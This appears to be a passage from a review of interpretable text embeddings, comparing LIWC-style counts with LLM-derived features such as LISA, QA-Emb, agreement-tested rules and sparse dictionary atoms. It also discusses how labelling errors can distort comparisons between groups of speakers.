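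SenteCon helps with word sense. Lin and Morency took sentences in which "bright" meant either shining or intelligent and compared the word's scores with those of synonyms for each meaning. The average similarity was 0.69 for the right meaning and 0.61 for the wrong one. Four other words, including "hard" and "cool", showed the same pattern. SenteCon is still weak on negation and can place "happy" and "not happy" in the same category. Lin and Morency rely on negated sentences being too rare to shift the category's average much, but a new sentence with "not happy" may still lie close to that average.

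SenteCon also can't replace LIWC for studying pronouns. Lin and Morency left out LIWC's 33 grammatical categories and kept the 52 that concern topics, so SenteCon has no score for "I". It would be easy to add one by taking a text's cosine with the average vector of "I", "me" and "my". That score might show how personal the text sounds, but it wouldn't measure how often those words occur.

Opitz and colleagues describe another approach, an encoder trained to use separate blocks of numbers in the embedding for aspects of meaning such as negation, quantity and who did what to whom. It can show that "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" are similar in their concepts but less so in their quantities. But a block is only interpretable when comparing two texts, so it can't give a single interview a negation score.

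### Asking a language model about style

Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, started from OpenAI's GPT-3's descriptions of the style of 10,000 Reddit posts instead of LIWC's categories. GPT-3 answered 93 prompts about each post, and a second step rewrote the answers as about 1.3 million different short statements, such as "The author is using a casual tone". The researchers trained a smaller model to judge whether a statement fits a text, then chose 768 statements for the final version, LISA. Each number in a LISA vector is the estimated probability that one statement is true of the text.

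The smaller model's judgments had an average correlation of 0.34 with existing labels in 21 datasets, but the correlations varied widely. The correlation was 0.79 for sentiment in Yelp reviews and 0.60 for informal language in one dataset, but only 0.20 for formality in another. It was below 0.1 for incorrect grammar and practically zero for whether the author was a Democrat. Even when a statement describes a text clearly, the model's judgment of whether it applies may therefore be close to a guess.

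A test of matching texts by style shows where LISA improves on counting and where it doesn't. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Difference in style | LIWC | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Simple or complex | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Contractions | 0.99 | 0.77 |

LIWC was almost perfect on contractions, which have a fixed spelling, and little better than guessing on everything else. LISA's scores were more even. Its average fell to 0.03 in a harder version of the test, where the wrong answer had the same content as the text to be matched. LISA matched texts by content rather than style nearly every time, so its style statements evidently reflect a lot of content. The other encoders mostly did badly too.

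Patel and colleagues also inspected 2,000 of LISA's highest-scoring statements. About 10% were plainly wrong, and another 6% came from misleading associations. For example, LISA gave a very high score to the statement that an excited post about a video game used two exclamation marks. The post had none, which a simple count would have shown.

### Embeddings made of yes/no questions

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues introduced QA-Emb, an embedding in which each number is the answer to a yes/no question about the text, such as "Does the input mention time?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, and two smaller language models answered them. The only training is choosing the questions.

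Three people listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner, and a ridge regression predicted their brain responses from the answers to questions about the last ten words they had heard. The correlation between predicted and actual responses averaged 0.116. This was 26% higher than with an older set of 985 readable features and 5% higher than with BERT, but 7% lower than with the best Llama model. For one listener, just 29 questions predicted responses better than all 985 older features (0.122 against 0.118). The smaller set is easier to interpret because a person can read 29 questions in a minute.

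QA-Emb did much worse at search. Benara and colleagues generated 2,000 questions for a collection of about 5,200 documents, and QA-Emb's mean reciprocal rank was 0.45. BM25, a standard formula for matching words, scored 0.77, and the two together scored 0.80. Knowing that a query mentions a place helps little when the searcher wants one particular place. Opitz and colleagues think it is hard to find questions that work across many kinds of text, and note that such methods have mostly been compared with weak alternatives.

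The language models' answers also contain errors, averaging 80 to 82% accuracy on 54 classification tasks. The models were least accurate at identifying texts about mathematical research, because they answered yes for most texts from other quantitative fields. In a study of depression, a question such as "Is the speaker hopeless?" could fail in the same way if the model answered yes for anyone who talked about illness.

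### Testing whether people agree

A readable name is useful only if different people would apply it to the same texts. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, made this a requirement. Their measure is Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

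Suppose two raters each find irony in 10% of texts and agree on 90% of all texts. They would agree on 82% by chance, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. They agree mostly on texts where neither found irony.

In their method, a language model compares texts with opposite labels and proposes features that might distinguish them. Some are patterns that a program can search for, such as a final game score. Others are rules that require reading the text, such as whether it cites a law without telling a personal story. Two other language models apply each of these rules separately, and a rule is kept only if their agreement (κ) is at least 0.70 and the rule improves prediction beyond the features already chosen.

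The researchers also wanted features that don't just restate the label. A rival method, the Text Bottleneck Model, identified sports news using "mention of athlete or sports team", which nearly restated the label, with a correlation of 0.94. The new method can reject features whose correlation with the label exceeds a set limit, but the researchers switched this filter off to see whether it was needed. Without it, the highest correlation among the chosen features was 0.59.

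The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Task | Agreement-tested features | Text Bottleneck Model | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news | 0.885 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Sarcasm | 0.575 | 0.705 | 0.680 |
| Deceptive reviews | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.860 |
| Average of ten tasks | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.782 |

The two sets of named features tied on average, and the embedding beat both. Sarcasm is one of the main things word counts miss, and the agreement-tested features detected it barely better than chance. The bottleneck model did better by using concepts like "mock sincerity", which is nearly a synonym for sarcasm.

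The researchers recruited 232 people to check the features. On all ten tasks, 38 of them judged the new features less likely to restate the label. The other 194 applied the definitions to texts from two tasks. On sarcasm, agreement between people averaged 0.69 for the new features and 0.27 for the bottleneck model's concepts. On science and technology news, the averages were 0.68 and 0.45.

Part of this advantage comes from the features that are search patterns, because a fixed search gives the same result whichever language model uses it. The reading rules are a harder test, and for five of them on the science and technology task, the language models agreed at 0.75 but people agreed at only 0.39. Two models with similar training can evidently share an interpretation that human readers don't, so agreement between models can't fully replace a check by people.

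### Breaking up the encoder's own vectors

All these methods need someone, or a language model, to suggest the features. A sparse dictionary starts from the encoder's vectors. The word "dictionary" here means a set of directions, called atoms, and not a list of words. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, learned 64 atoms from the token vectors of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small similarity encoder. They rebuilt each token's vector x from only a few atoms at a time:

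x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₆₄d₆₄

Each d is an atom, and each z measures how strongly the token activates it. Mean pooling averages the token embeddings, so the text's embedding is the same sum with each z replaced by its average over the tokens. A researcher can therefore trace the embedding back to atoms, and from there to words.

Some atoms were easy to name. One responded mainly to adjectives before nouns, such as "technical" and "major", and another to surnames. A third responded to numbers such as 400 and 1500, though only 63% of its activity fell on words with the matching grammatical role. Finding such atoms is less surprising because the training also rewarded atoms for predicting part of speech and grammatical role, though not for qualities such as irony.

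To find out which atoms survive pooling, Tehenan and colleagues multiplied each atom's average activation by its dot product with the embedding s:

contribution of atom k = z̄ₖ × (dₖ · s)

If the atoms rebuild the embedding exactly, their contributions add up to its squared norm. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, while punctuation and numbers contributed little. Averaging over tokens makes rare features weaker in longer texts. If only one token activates an atom, at strength 2, the atom's average activation is 0.2 in a 10-token text and 0.02 in a 100-token one.

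As with length, a strong presence in the embedding doesn't show that an atom separates groups of texts. Tehenan and colleagues did not compare groups, but their decomposition would make this easy for a linear classifier with weights w. The gap between the average scores of groups A and B is approximately

gap ≈ Σ (z̄ₖ in A − z̄ₖ in B) × (w · dₖ)

Each term is one atom's share of the separation. Someone would still have to interpret the important atoms, but they could turn out to be cues no one had thought to list. Whatever the atoms don't reconstruct remains unexplained.

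### Exact counts and fallible labels

A pronoun count is narrow, but anyone can apply its rule by hand, and the same dictionary and settings will give the same result in ten years. Labels from a language model can cover tone, irony and who is suffering, but Yeh and colleagues note that these labels depend on the prompt and the model, are harder to reproduce, and raise privacy concerns when the texts are medical. Saving a fixed copy of the model solves only the reproducibility problem, because the copy will repeat the model's errors, such as LISA's detection of two exclamation marks that aren't in the text.

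Labeling errors can also create or hide differences between groups. Suppose that 10% of depressed speakers' answers are ironic, compared with 5% of other speakers' answers, and a language model detects 90% of the ironic ones. If it also wrongly labels 10% of sincere answers as ironic in both groups, it will label 18% of depressed speakers' answers and 14% of other speakers' answers as ironic. Irony that is twice as common among depressed speakers will then appear less than a third more common. If the false-alarm rate is 15% among the other speakers, perhaps because they joke more, the model will label nearly 19% of their answers as ironic and the difference will reverse.

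A single accuracy figure for the whole collection would not reveal a difference in error rates between groups. To measure that difference, people need to label a sample from each group without knowing which group a text came from. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 400 sincere answers per group. Length and pronouns don't need this labelling because a count already gives the exact number.
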